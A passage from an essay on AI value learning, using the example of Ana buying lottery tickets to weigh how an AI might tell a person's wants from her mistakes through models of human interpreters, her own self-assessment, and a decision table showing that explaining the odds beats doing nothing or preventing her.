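An AI may use its own mind to break the tie only if its decisions go wrong where Ana's do and there is some way, apart from its own reports, to tell which of its internal states are wants. Researchers could check the first condition on choices that have a known right answer. No current system clearly meets the second. The AI can still use its own thinking to work out, for example, what Ana will conclude from a change in the lottery's rules, but this helps it understand her beliefs, not what she values.

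### An AI that models human interpreters

Armstrong prefers an AI that learns how people interpret each other. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, he says we have to get our "empathy machine" into the AI. The AI could predict our behaviour well without it, but needs it to divide that behaviour into wants and mistakes as we would.

Armstrong has considered doing this with labelled examples. People would tell the system that one choice shows a bias, that another shows a preference, and that people often overlook options they have never seen. At best, a few such labels would be enough for the system to work out the rest; at worst, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them. Armstrong expects the task to be hard because people interpret each other without being able to say how. A critic replied that people cannot say how they recognise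 a cat either, and that general learning methods did better at it than hand-written rules. Armstrong accepted that such methods might also work for interpreting people, with the right training data, but thought they would leave some preferences undefined.

Suppose an AI learns from thousands of people, of whom 60 per cent say that Ana enjoys the draw and 40 per cent say that she overrates her chances. With more data, the AI will become very sure that 60 per cent of interpreters think Ana enjoys the draw. It would have to assume that each interpreter is an independent and fairly accurate judge to treat that figure as the probability that she does enjoy it, but the interpreters share much of the same psychology.

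The AI would learn more by finding out why the interpreters disagree. Perhaps some know that Ana checks her ticket with shaking hands, and others know that she has told her landlord to expect the money soon. If they agree once everyone knows both facts, the AI has good reason to adopt their reading. If they still disagree, it should report the disagreement rather than average their answers. An AI may therefore legitimately use a model of human interpreters to choose between equally supported readings when well-informed people agree, they include people from Ana's own community, and nobody has evidence that they share a bias on that kind of question. The interpreters will all reject the reading on which Ana wants to lose her money, but they may never agree about whether she values the thrill.

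### An AI that relies on Ana's view of herself

Ana has a claim to say what she values that no other interpreter has, because it is her life. She also knows things nobody else can see, such as what she daydreams about on Thursday evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann still reject simply adopting a person's own assessment of her rationality, because that assessment would have been different if she had had a different history or been asked in a different way.

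Armstrong later proposed a more careful way of using it. The AI would rely on brief hypothetical questions that don't put Ana in an unusual state of mind, because long questioning can create new preferences. It would also consider her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish that she cared less about money. When a want rests on a false belief, the AI would look for the underlying want. In his example, someone wants to date a particular person because he thinks it will make him happy and respected. If he is wrong about that, the AI should conclude that he wants happiness and respect, and steer him away from dating that person. If Ana says she wants a ticket because it will pay her rent, the AI should conclude that she wants to be able to pay her rent.

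The AI can still influence the answers it gets. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether designers can get people to express their preferences in a way that more closely fits the model an algorithm assumes. This could make the algorithm's estimates more accurate if people's underlying wants stay the same. But Ana's answers could change because she expresses her wants differently or because the wants themselves have changed, and an interpreter cannot tell which from her behaviour alone. The method is safest where the designers have nothing to gain from a particular answer, so a lottery company's assistant should not be the one to ask her.

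Her own view may decide between the two readings if she knows the odds, if her answer stays much the same when the question comes in a different order or on a different day, and if nobody with an interest in the answer has coached her. Suppose she says several times, with the true odds in front of her, that two dollars is a fair price for a week of daydreaming. Tom may find that sad, but he no longer has good reason to call it a mistake. If she is shocked by the odds and says she feels a fool, the assistant has equally good reason to adopt the other reading. Many people will answer differently on different days, and then the question stays open.

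### Helping Ana while the question is open

An assistant can sometimes act without knowing which reading is right. Suppose leaving Ana alone has a value of 0. Explaining the odds to her once has a value of −1 if she buys for the thrill, because it is a little annoying, and 20 if she wants money, because she will probably stop. Preventing her from buying has a value of −30 if she wants the thrill and 25 if she wants money. These values are invented, but the probabilities in the table come from updating three interpretive priors on a long run of purchases.

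| Prior | Chance that she wants the thrill | Explain the odds once | Prevent her from buying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity | 0.91 | +0.9 | −25.1 |
| Humanity | 0.56 | +8.2 | −5.8 |
| Humanity, with the interpreter's own tastes | 0.24 | +15.0 | +11.8 |

Explaining the odds to Ana is the best of the three options in every row. It is better than leaving her alone unless the chance that she wants the thrill is above about 95 per cent, and better than preventing her unless that chance is below about 15 per cent. Three interpreters can therefore agree to explain the odds even if they will never agree about what she wants.

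This works because explaining takes little effort and leaves the decision with her. It also assumes that all three interpreters have ruled out the reading on which she always chooses what defeats her wants, since an explanation would not help such a person. Someone also had to weigh the loss of a pleasure against the loss of money, which is a judgement about what matters to Ana. If the assistant could only stop her or do nothing, the interpreters would disagree again, and whoever chose the prior would in effect have made the decision.
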